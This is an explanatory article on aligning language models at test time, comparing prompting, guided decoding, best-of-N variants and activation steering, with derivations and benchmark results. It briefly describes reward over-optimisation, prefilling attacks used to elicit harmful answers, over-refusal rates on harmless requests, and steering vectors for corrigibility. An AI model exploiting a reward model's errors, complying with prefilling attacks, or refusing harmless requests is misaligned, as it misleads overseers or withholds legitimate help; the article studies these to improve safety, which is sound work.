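# Aligning language models at test time by perturbing activations, compared with prompting and guided decoding

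## Where a model's output can be changed without changing its weights

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on the text it has received so far and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers who want a model to be helpful or to avoid harmful content usually train it further, which changes the weights. In test-time alignment, developers pursue the same goals without changing the weights, by intervening during generation to make the output fit a stated preference or rule.

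The best-known methods are rewriting the prompt, re-scoring the candidate next tokens with an outside measure (guided decoding), and adding a vector to the model's activations, the vectors it computes internally for each token at each layer. This last method is also called activation steering or representation editing. The methods differ in what they require of the user and in how long their effects last, both because of how a transformer, the standard design for language models, produces a token.

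### From prompt to sampled token

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model splits the text into tokens and looks up an embedding for each one, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents this as a running sum in which every block adds its output to the token's vector. The successive states of that vector are called activations, or hidden states.

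In the attention block, the model computes three more vectors from each token's activation: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the products into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. The model therefore stores them in the key-value (KV) cache. Each new token then needs only one pass through the layers, during which attention reads the earlier keys and values from the cache. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) point out in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that a developer can also compute the cache for a standing instruction once and reuse it across requests.

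At the top of the stack stands the last hidden state, $o_t$. The output matrix $W$ has one row, $w_y$, for every token $y$ in the vocabulary, and the product $w_y \cdot o_t$ is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, which gives a probability for each token. A sampler draws one, say "Paris", and the model processes it as the next input. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, write the whole step in one line:

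$$y_t \sim \text{Softmax}(W o_t), \qquad h_{t+1},\, o_{t+1} = f_{LM}(h_t, y_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the cache, $y_t$ is the sampled token and $f_{LM}$ is the pass through the layers. (The paper calls $o_t$ the logit, a word most authors reserve for the scores $W o_t$.) The right-hand side has only two inputs, the cache and the sampled token, so whatever a developer does at step $t$ can affect step $t+1$ only through them.

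### Four places to intervene

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, divides inference-time control into prompting, manipulation of the latent space (the activations) and decoding. *PromptCD* (2026) uses nearly the same division. Choosing among finished responses can usefully be treated as a fourth category because it requires very little access to the model.

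| What the developer changes | Access needed | Route to later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Text in, text out | The cache, from the first token on |
| Activations below the last hidden state | Weights | The cache and the sampled token |
| The last hidden state | Weights | The sampled token only |
| Next-token probabilities | Logits | The sampled token only |
| The choice among finished responses | Text in, text out | None within the response |

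The access column follows *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), which grades methods by whether they need a text interface, the logits or activation hooks. A hook is code that intercepts a layer's output and modifies it before the next layer receives it. In practice, using hooks means running the model on one's own machines with access to its weights, though the hooks don't change them.

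Prompting needs the least access to the model, only a text interface, and the prompt affects the whole response because its keys and values stay in the cache. Developers can also choose among finished responses through a text interface. In best-of-N sampling, they generate N responses and keep the one with the highest score from a separate model.

Guided decoding needs access to the logits. ARGS, for example, adds a reward score to each candidate token's logit, and controlled decoding uses a learned prediction of the final reward. These adjustments don't directly change the cache, so if the sampler draws the same token it would have drawn without them, the next step starts from the same state.

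An edit to an activation can last longer. Huang's rule is that an edit persists if it can affect a key or value that later steps will read. If a developer adds a vector at layer 15 of a 32-layer model, the current token's keys and values change from layer 16 upwards. These enter the cache, and every later token attends to them. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) isolates this route in an experiment on numerical answers. An edit just before the answer left the first digit unchanged, a 1 in both runs. The experimenters then removed the edit and let the model process that digit, but the runs still diverged, one towards 17 and the other towards 15. Exchanging the affected cache entries in layers 30 to 35 exactly reproduced the opposite run's next-token distribution. The architecture guarantees that exact match, as the paper acknowledges, but the case shows that an edit can still affect later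 predictions after a step in which the visible text did not change.

Belitsky and colleagues regard this persistence as a hazard. An edit repeated at every token affects later layers and later tokens, and small changes can compound until the text deteriorates. They instead alter the cached keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt, and then let generation run normally.

The last hidden state is a special case. No attention layer lies above it, so a perturbation $u_t$ there never enters the cache. Its whole effect is

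$$W(o_t + u_t) = W o_t + W u_t,$$

which raises or lowers the logit of each token $y$ by $w_y \cdot u_t$. (Many models apply a normalisation just before $W$. An edit made ahead of it has a less tidy effect on the scores, but still leaves the cache untouched.) Perturbing the last hidden state is therefore equivalent to a restricted kind of guided decoding. With 4,096 numbers in $o_t$ and a vocabulary of 32,000, the sizes in a typical 7-billion-parameter model of 2023, the developer has 4,096 quantities to set and cannot move 32,000 scores independently. Tokens with similar rows in $W$ rise and fall together. This bears directly on RE-Control, the method of Kong and colleagues, because their equations allow perturbations of the cache as well but their experiments perturb only $o_t$.

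An edit at the last layer can still have a large effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a single vector added at one layer of a frozen model. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the base model and full training. Much of its effect came from making "To" more likely as the first generated token. Appending "To" to the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama3.1-8B-It, the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap. The last-layer vector also worked differently from vectors at earlier layers. Those vectors produced similar average shifts in the final activations (cosine similarity of at least 0.75), while the last-layer vector's shift had a similarity of only about 0.21 to theirs.

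### The objective and its solution

Most of these methods rely on a reward model to compare responses. This is a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a complete response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. People compare pairs of responses, and training adjusts the network until the preferred response $y_w$ tends to score above the rejected one $y_l$. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag et al., 2024) gives the usual loss as $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher than the rejected one.

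The network has learned only from complete responses, so its score for an unfinished one is unreliable. A value function $V$ instead predicts, from the unfinished response, the reward that the finished one will get. In Kong and colleagues' formulation, the reward is zero until the model emits its stopping token. Before then, the value of a state equals the average value of the states that may follow it.

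Raising the reward without limit would be a mistake. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and text that exploits its errors can score very well; researchers call the result reward over-optimisation. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from the original model $p$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ is the average, over responses drawn from the new distribution $\pi$, of $\log(\pi/p)$. It is zero when the two distributions coincide, and $\beta$ sets its price. The problem has an exact solution:

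$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

with $Z(x)$ the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, read the same formula as Bayes' rule: the original model is the prior, and $\exp(r/\beta)$ is proportional to the likelihood that a person prefers the response.

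Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with probability 0.9 and reward 0, and B with probability 0.1 and reward 2. With $\beta = 1$, A keeps its weight of 0.9 and B's becomes $0.1 \times e^2 \approx 0.739$. Dividing both weights by their sum, 1.639, gives A a probability of about 0.55 and B about 0.45. Expected reward rises from 0.2 to 0.90 with a KL penalty of 0.41, so the net value is 0.49, compared with 0.2 for the unchanged model. Always answering B would give a reward of 2 but a KL penalty of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, for a net value of $-0.30$. The optimal probability of B is 0.86 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.12 at $\beta = 10$.

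The formula scales the original model's probabilities according to reward. A response to which the original model gives a one-in-a-million chance needs a reward about $13.8\beta$ higher to become as likely as one that was nearly certain. Kong and colleagues criticize prompting and guided decoding because their performance depends on the original model. Under this objective, the ideal answer also depends on the original model, whichever method one uses to approach it.

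Methods can only approach the target distribution, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response and nobody can compute it for real text. Best-of-N sampling gets near the target by drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. In the example, six samples include B with probability $1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47$, close to the optimal 0.45, but 22 samples include it with probability 0.90. Faria and Smith make the general point that increasing N keeps moving the output towards higher reward and away from the original model, rather than converging on a fixed target distribution.

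Guided decoding has to apply the KL-regularized formula one token at a time. The exact rule multiplies each candidate token's probability by the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over all the ways the response could continue. Using a value function that predicts average reward is therefore slightly inaccurate. If half the continuations earn 0 and half earn 2, the average reward is 1, but the exact rule at $\beta = 1$ uses $\ln((1+e^2)/2) \approx 1.43$. RE-Control replaces the KL term with a penalty on the squared length of the activation perturbation. A hand-written prompt or a fixed steering vector isn't calculated from such a formula, so one can only check afterwards how much reward it gained and what it made worse.

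### Fine-tuning, and why people avoid it

The usual way to pursue this objective is to change the weights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on human comparisons, then trains the language model to increase that reward while staying close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, as Wu (2025) explains in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*.

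Faria and Smith list four drawbacks of fine-tuning. It is expensive for large models, and outsiders cannot do it when the developer keeps the weights private. It produces one set of weights for all prompts, which makes the model somewhat worse on any particular prompt. It also trains the model on a single notion of what people prefer, although users differ. Private weights are a reason to use prompting or best-of-N sampling, which need only text, but not activation perturbation, which needs access to the weights as much as fine-tuning does. The case for perturbing activations must therefore rest on cost and the ease of switching between objectives.

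*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the alternatives on eight criteria. A plus means that studies commonly demonstrate the property, a minus means that they regularly report a limitation or drawback, and a zero means that the evidence is mixed, thin or dependent on the task. Difference-based steering computes its vector from the activations of contrasting examples, while optimisation-based steering learns the intervention by training.

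| Criterion | Prompting | Fine-tuning and RLHF | Difference-based steering | Optimisation-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | + | + | + |
| Generalisation to new settings | 0 | + | 0 | + |
| Specificity (few side effects) | 0 | − | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | 0 |
| Data efficiency | + | − | + | 0 |
| Composability | + | − | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | + | − | 0 | 0 |
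| Reversibility | + | − | + | + |

Based on these ratings, the paper recommends changing the weights for global and permanent changes in behaviour, prompting for quick and exploratory work, and steering for conditional or temporary changes. The ratings summarise published results rather than new experiments, and the paper calls them "indicative rather than definitive". Some of the pluses are generous. For example, difference-based steering gets a plus for reliability on test data that match the data used to build the vector, and the same appendix warns that the acceptable range of steering strengths is often narrow.

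The comparison also has no row for guided decoding, or for perturbations that an algorithm recomputes at every token. Ostermann and colleagues say steering needs no gradient computation at deployment, which is true of adding a ready-made vector. RE-Control, however, needs a value function trained on sampled and scored responses, and it computes gradients of that function during generation. The favourable ratings for compute and data therefore do not necessarily apply to it.

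## Guided decoding: scoring tokens and partial responses

The KL-regularised objective determines the ideal score for each token or stretch of text in guided decoding. Practical methods can only estimate this score, and they differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### The ideal next-token rule

Under the objective's solution, the probability of a complete response is proportional to $p(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. A rule for single tokens follows from adding up these probabilities over all responses that begin in the same way. Let $y_{\le t}$ be the first $t$ tokens and $z$ a continuation that the original model might write. Define the value of the opening as

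$$V^*(y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,\, y_{\le t}\, z)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

All responses with this opening then have a total probability of $p(y_{\le t} \mid x)\exp(V^*(y_{\le t})/\beta)/Z(x)$. Dividing by the same total for the opening one token shorter gives the next-token rule:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\!\left(\frac{V^*(y_{\le t}) - V^*(y_{<t})}{\beta}\right).$$

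The term $V^*(y_{<t})$ is the same for every candidate token, so a sampler can leave it out, multiply each candidate's original probability by $\exp(V^*(y_{\le t})/\beta)$, and rescale. If $V^*$ is known, doing this at every step gives exactly the distribution in the whole-response formula, because the values of successive partial responses cancel when the token probabilities are multiplied together.

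Estimating $V^*$ directly takes a great deal of computation. With ten candidate tokens at each of 128 positions and twenty sampled continuations for each candidate, a single response would require 25,600 continuations. Xu and colleagues note that some early methods did complete a response for every candidate token. Scoring the unfinished text with an ordinary reward model takes less computation, but such models are trained only on complete responses. If the text so far ends in "harm", the next token may make it "harmless" or "harmful", and the reward model has not been trained to average over the two.

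### ARGS, controlled decoding and GenARM

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, took the cheap alternative. At each step the language model proposes its $k$ most likely tokens. The reward model reads the prompt, the response so far and one candidate $v$, and the method adds its verdict to the language model's own score:

$$s(v) = \text{LM}(v \mid x_{<t}) + w \cdot r([x_{<t}, v]).$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the prompt and the response so far, and $w$ is the weight of the reward. The greedy version takes the candidate with the highest score, and the stochastic version samples a candidate with probability proportional to $\exp(s(v)/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. If the first term is a log-probability and $\tau = 1$, the stochastic version is the ideal rule for the $k$ candidates, except that $w$ replaces $1/\beta$ and the reward of the unfinished text replaces $V^*$.

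Each token requires one pass through the language model and $k$ passes through the reward model. Khanov and colleagues used $k = 10$ and trained the reward model from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that generated the text, so every token took eleven passes through models of about that size. On HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people marked the more helpful or harmless of two replies, average reward rose by 19.56% over greedy decoding, though this was measured with the same reward model that guided the text. In a separate comparison with GPT-4 as judge, the ARGS response won or tied in 64.33% of cases. Raising $w$ increased the reward only up to a point, after which the reward fell and responses became less relevant to their prompts. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours tokens with a good immediate score at the expense of the whole response, which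 is the error one would expect from using $r$ where the rule needs $V^*$.

Controlled decoding, which Sidharth Mudgal and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the reward model with a value function, also called a prefix scorer. To train it, one samples responses from the original model, scores each when it is complete, and teaches the network to predict that score from earlier points in the text. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, write the resulting rule as

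$$\pi_g(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp(\lambda V_t),$$

where $V_t$ is the predicted average reward after adding the candidate and $\lambda$ does the work of $1/\beta$. In their version the scorer is a small three-layer network that reads the language model's hidden state. The scorer itself is cheap, but the language model has to process each candidate before there is a hidden state to read. The prediction also applies to one model and one reward, since it averages over that model's own continuations. Changing either means training again.

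Putting an average reward in the exponent caused only a slight error in the earlier example, but the error becomes large when $\lambda$ is high. Suppose the reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, so that $V_t$ is the probability of a safe ending. The exact multiplier is then $1 - V_t + V_t e^{\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 10$, the strongest setting that Einbinder and colleagues tested, the exact multiplier gives a token with an even chance of a safe ending half the weight of a token that guarantees one, whereas $\exp(\lambda V_t)$ gives it 1/148 of the weight. With this kind of reward, a developer who has a good estimate of $V_t$ could use the exact multiplier instead.

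GenARM, the method of Xu and colleagues, builds the token scores into the reward model. Its reward model has the form of a language model $\pi_r$, and the reward of a response is the sum of its token log-probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Training uses ordinary preference pairs and raises this sum for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. During generation, the sampler multiplies the two models' probabilities:

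$$\tilde{\pi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}.$$

One pass through the language model and one through the reward model score every token in the vocabulary, so the computation doesn't grow with the number of candidates. A 7-billion-parameter reward model can guide a 70-billion-parameter language model with roughly a tenth more computation per token. A user can also combine several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and change the exponent on each without any training.

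Xu and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to this form excludes no preference. For any reward $r$, the function $\log(\exp r(x,y) / \sum_{y'} \exp r(x,y'))$ is a log-probability, and it differs from $r$ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone, which cancels when one compares responses to the same prompt. But the proof concerns distributions over whole responses, which the token rule only approximates. Summing over continuations as before shows that the exact rule has a further factor, the average of $\pi_r(z \mid x, y_{\le t})^{1/\beta}$ over continuations $z$ from the original model. GenARM omits this factor, so it can favour a token that has high probability under both models even if no continuation after it does.

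The methods also differ in how they work when the reward model and the language model use different tokenisers. ARGS can pass plain text to its reward model, which may split it into different tokens, although a half-finished word may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. GenARM multiplies the two models' probabilities for the same token, so the models need the same vocabulary or a way to translate between vocabularies. A scorer that takes the language model's own hidden states as input doesn't need a separate tokeniser.

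### The curse of horizon

By 2025 researchers were using ARGS and GenARM mainly as baselines for methods that work on longer stretches of text. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give one argument for longer stretches in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*. If every token is a separate decision and the reward arrives only at the end, it is hard to work out which of several hundred decisions led to the reward, a difficulty they call the curse of horizon. Mistakes also accumulate, because all later choices depend on the tokens already chosen. If a scorer chose wrongly at one token in a hundred, independently each time, 28% of 128-token responses would contain no wrong choice, but only about one in 23,000 responses of 1,000 tokens would.

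Rewriting whole responses avoids this problem, but there are so many possible rewrites that a search rarely finds a better one (the curse of dimensionality). Wang and colleagues therefore work with segments of intermediate length. A segment is about a sentence in translation and a unit test that the code has passed in programming. Their method first generates one complete response. Then, in each of three rounds, it samples three more, for a total of ten, divides them into segments, scores the segments and stores the best in a small buffer. The next round's prompt includes the stored segments so that the model can build on them.

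Wang and colleagues tested the method on literary translation from Chinese with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The scores below come from a paragraph-level version of COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

| Method | Into English | Into Russian | Into German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 84.36 | 86.28 | 88.97 |
| ARGS | 63.99 | 43.03 | 51.97 |
| GenARM | 61.18 | 55.67 | 60.96 |
| RE-Control | 86.39 | 84.97 | 87.16 |
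| Best-of-60 | 90.97 | 84.86 | 82.74 |
| Textual Model Predictive Control | 94.62 | 91.53 | 91.73 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.54 | 89.11 | 93.47 |

ARGS and GenARM made translations 20 to 43 points worse than the unmodified model's. In translations into English, about a third of their sentences had no counterpart, compared with about a tenth of the unmodified model's. A missing counterpart usually means that the model omitted or invented text.

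These results fit the horizon argument but do not establish it. The body of the paper contains no proof and supports the argument only with these experiments and a citation to work on reinforcement learning. Best-of-60 has no horizon problem because it scores only finished translations, yet it still fell below the unmodified model in Russian and German. The reward model was trained on rankings from MetricX, a different automatic measure from COMET, and the drop suggests that optimizing for the reward did not reliably improve the COMET score. This mismatch may also have contributed to the poor results of ARGS and GenARM.

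The method solved 61% of 500 short Python problems. TPO, in which the model revises its answer in response to written critiques, solved 48%. The share of tests passed was both the reward during generation and the basis of the final measure, so the comparison with TPO is informative, but the 61% does not predict how well the method would write code without access to tests. For long conversational replies, GPT-4 preferred the method's responses to those of best-of-20, which generates twice as many responses, and to those of a model fine-tuned with DPO.

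### Best-of-N and its successors

Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model to score only complete responses, which is what developers trained it to do. It also works with any tokeniser. However, it has to generate $N$ full responses and then score each one, which requires $N$ language-model passes for every token the user sees, in addition to the scoring.

One can work out how far it moves the model. Give each response a percentile $u$, the share of the original model's responses that have a lower reward. For a random response, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$, its density is $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(N u^{N-1})$ over winning responses, and because the average of $\log u$ for a winner is $-1/N$, the result is

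$$D_{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N = 16$ this gives $2.773 - 0.938 \approx 1.84$ nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). The formula is an upper bound, because the true divergence is smaller when several responses tie on reward. The bound grows slowly, to 3.17 nats at $N = 64$ and 5.93 at $N = 1024$, while the computation grows in proportion to $N$.

This slow growth limits what sampling can find. If the original model gives a good response once in a thousand attempts, 16 samples have a 1.6% chance of including one. More samples also give the reward model more chances to be wrong. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then by Faria and Smith's approximation, best-of-16 resembles the ideal distribution at $\beta \approx 0.62\sigma$ and best-of-1024 resembles it at $\beta \approx 0.32\sigma$. Going from 16 to 1,024 samples therefore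 roughly halves the penalty for departing from the original model, whether or not the reward model is accurate enough to justify this. In Faria and Smith's tests on grade-school mathematics, the error rate of best-of-N first fell with more samples and then rose.

Soft best-of-N addresses this by drawing one of the $N$ responses at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. As $N$ grows, the output approaches the ideal distribution for the chosen $\beta$. In the earlier example, where response B had an original probability of 0.1 and an ideal probability of 0.45, ordinary best-of-16 returns B 81% of the time. Soft best-of-16 is within 0.08 nats of the ideal distribution, according to a bound that *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) quotes from earlier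 work.

Geuter and colleagues also shorten the time to an answer, by up to 28%. A small draft model $\pi_S$ writes $n$ versions of the next step in a mathematical argument, and the large model $\pi_B$ computes the probability it would have assigned to each version in one pass. The method then selects a version using the adjusted reward $r + \beta \log(\pi_B/\pi_S)$, which corrects for the small model having written the text. If the selected step scores too low, the large model writes the step itself. The method relies on a process reward model, which developers train to judge partial solutions step by step, so it can score unfinished text where such a model exists, as it does for mathematics.

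QAlign, Faria and Smith's own method, approaches the ideal distribution through a chain of revisions. It starts with a complete response $y$, picks a random position, and asks the model to rewrite everything from there on. It then accepts the new response $y'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y') - r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\},$$

where $|y|$ is the length in tokens. With $\beta = 0.5$, a rewrite of equal length whose reward is 0.5 lower has a 37% chance of acceptance. Over many steps, the chain visits responses in proportion to their ideal probabilities, because the language model's own probabilities cancel out of the formula. The method therefore needs no logits, only a model that will continue from a given opening. The drawback is that each revision has to wait for the one before it.

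With 1,024 samples from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, QAlign averaged 67.1% over five benchmarks, while best-of-N averaged 53.5%. Much of that gap comes from how the methods choose a final answer. QAlign takes the answer on which its samples most agree. Majority voting over ordinary samples, without any reward model, already reached 62.3%, so QAlign's 4.8-point gain over majority voting is the more informative comparison. Faria and Smith also compared QAlign with majority voting on the DPO-trained version of the same model, which averaged 65.6%. QAlign was ahead on advanced mathematics (58.0% against 55.8%) and on TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions (51.5% against 45.4%), and slightly behind on the other three benchmarks. Its results were close to the fine-tuned model's without any change to the weights, but it had to generate 1,024 responses per question.

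### Methods built for safety

Guidance that makes unsafe responses safer can also disturb responses that were already fine. Einbinder and colleagues designed value-filtered decoding to limit this. It draws a token from the original model, estimates the probability $V_t$ that the finished response will be safe, and accepts the token if $V_t$ is at least a threshold $c$. Otherwise it draws again. If every candidate in a batch fails, it takes the one with the highest estimate. Tokens that meet the threshold keep their original relative probabilities, so a small error in $V_t$ matters only if it moves a token across $c$.

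With perfect estimates, there is a limit on how often the filter interferes with a response that would have been safe. Suppose the original model answers a prompt safely with probability $q$. Among responses whose $V_t$ at some point drops below $c$, fewer than a share $c$ end safely, by the definition of $V_t$. For each unsafe response that drops below the threshold there are thus at most $c/(1-c)$ safe ones. Unsafe responses make up only $1-q$ of the total, so the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs is at most

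$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

For $q = 0.9$, the limit is 11% when $c = 0.5$ and under 4% when $c = 0.25$. Real estimates contain errors, so Einbinder and colleagues use a separate set of safe responses to choose a $c$ that keeps the guarantee for new prompts of the same kind.

In the robustness test, with no noise added to the value estimates, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5% on HH-RLHF prompts, from 76% to 93.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 86% to 92.5% on BeaverTails; the last two are collections of prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. Controlled decoding with the same estimates reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. The comparison favors the filter, because controlled decoding ran at $\lambda = 0.2$, where a token certain to lead to a safe response gains only 22% in weight over one certain to lead to an unsafe response, while the filter ran at settings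 that allowed it to disturb 45% to 85% of safe responses. Over the full range of settings, the filter kept responses closer to the original model's than competing methods did at the same level of safety, and its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about the same or somewhat better. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both supplied the safety labels for training the estimator and judged the results, so any blind spot it has would affect both the training and the evaluation.

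InferenceGuard, the method in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), instead gives each response a safety budget and subtracts from it whenever a separate model classifies the text as harmful. The language model samples several blocks of tokens. For each block, a small network called a critic predicts whether any budget will be left at the end of the response and how well the finished response will do its task. InferenceGuard heavily penalizes blocks that the critic predicts will exhaust the budget, then continues from the blocks that score best.

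InferenceGuard's critic takes the key-value cache and the last hidden state as input, which Kong and colleagues also use to describe a model's state, but it changes neither. InferenceGuard is therefore guided decoding, even though Ji and colleagues describe it as working in the model's latent space. It intervenes inside a generation step only when no sampled block is safe. At each position, it then lowers the logits of the tokens that the failed blocks had there, so that the next attempts differ.

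On PKU-SafeRLHF, 91.04% of responses from Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, stayed within the budget, as did all responses from Beaver-7B-v3, which has had such training. The "almost surely" in the title refers to a theorem about an ideal procedure. If exceeding the budget has infinite cost and some policy can still keep the total cost finite, the optimal policy exceeds the budget with probability zero. The theorem doesn't cover the practical search, which uses a learned critic and a finite number of samples. "Safe" also means safe according to the cost model, and a response can satisfy such a model without being useful. For example, a version of ARGS with a penalty for safety violations produced mostly very short responses.

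### Using the reward model's gradient

All these methods depend on the original model to propose the text that they score. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) try to reach text that the model might not propose on its own. Their method monitors the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. When entropy exceeds a threshold, the method computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the tokens written so far. This gradient estimates how the reward would change if a given token were replaced, and the method uses it to select a single "nudging" token to insert. The model then continues writing until entropy exceeds the threshold again. The method generates a few candidates for each segment and keeps the one with the highest reward.

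Lin and Zhang tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their safety test used a prefilling attack, in which the attacker supplies the first words of a compliant answer to a harmful request. The competing methods included CARDS, which samples a response one segment at a time and rejects segments with low rewards. The last column gives the running time for 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning.

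| Method | Successful attacks | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 54.0% | 44.1% | – |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 50.3% | 528 |
| Gradient-guided | 26.2% | 54.0% | 367 |

The time advantage depends on the task. On short HH-RLHF replies, the gradient method took 252 minutes, longer than ARGS (212), best-of-64 (201) or CARDS (92). In a test of excessive caution, it refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64 and 6.0% for the unmodified model. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, its advantage in resisting attacks nearly disappeared, with 59.4% of attacks succeeding, compared with 60.5% for CARDS.

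Lin and Zhang also removed the gradient and let the model generate its own segments at the same uncertain positions. Successful attacks rose from 26% to 38%, but accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell only from 54.0% to 52.9%. The gradient may matter less on MMLU-Pro because the original model already generates good reasoning steps often enough for a reward model to find them. Under a prefilling attack, the original model rarely generates a refusal, so the reward model has few to select.

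## Fixed steering: adding the same vector at every token

Guided decoding chooses among tokens or passages that the model proposes. Activation steering instead changes the vectors from which the model computes its proposals. In the simplest form, the developer finds one direction $v$ before generation starts and adds it to the activations at a chosen layer:

$$a'_t = a_t + \lambda v.$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation of token $t$ at that layer and $\lambda$ is the strength. The perturbation $u_t = \lambda v$ is the same for every token that receives it. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) calls this constant activation steering. Its examples include activation addition, contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention, which differ mainly in how they find $v$ and where they add it.

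All three methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a model represents a trait, such as positive sentiment or a tendency to refuse, by how far an activation lies along some direction. If this holds for a trait, moving activations along that direction should strengthen the trait in the text.

### Directions from contrasting texts

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The developer runs the model on both, records the activations entering one layer, and subtracts the second set from the first to get a steering vector. When a user's prompt arrives, the developer multiplies this vector by a coefficient and adds it to the same layer's input at a few token positions. Adding a vector made from the word "weddings" at the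 best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

A single pair of prompts also differs in ways that have nothing to do with the trait, and the subtraction keeps those differences too. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages them out over hundreds of pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built the pairs from multiple-choice questions. One question tells the model that its developers want it to use more slang and asks whether it consents, with "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" as the options. Consenting counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction or change. The developer appends the letter of the corrigible answer, runs the model, and records the activation at that letter, then does the same with the other letter. The steering vector is the mean difference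 over the dataset $D$:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in D} \left[ a(x, y^+) - a(x, y^-) \right],$$

where $x$ is the question, $y^+$ the answer that shows the trait and $y^-$ the other answer. Both runs contain the same question, so most of what is specific to the question cancels. The letters do not cancel within a pair. If the trait contributes $b$ to the difference and the change from B to A contributes $\ell$, a pair with the trait under A gives $b + \ell$ and a pair with the trait under B gives $b - \ell$. Their average is $b$, provided that each letter stands for the trait equally often.

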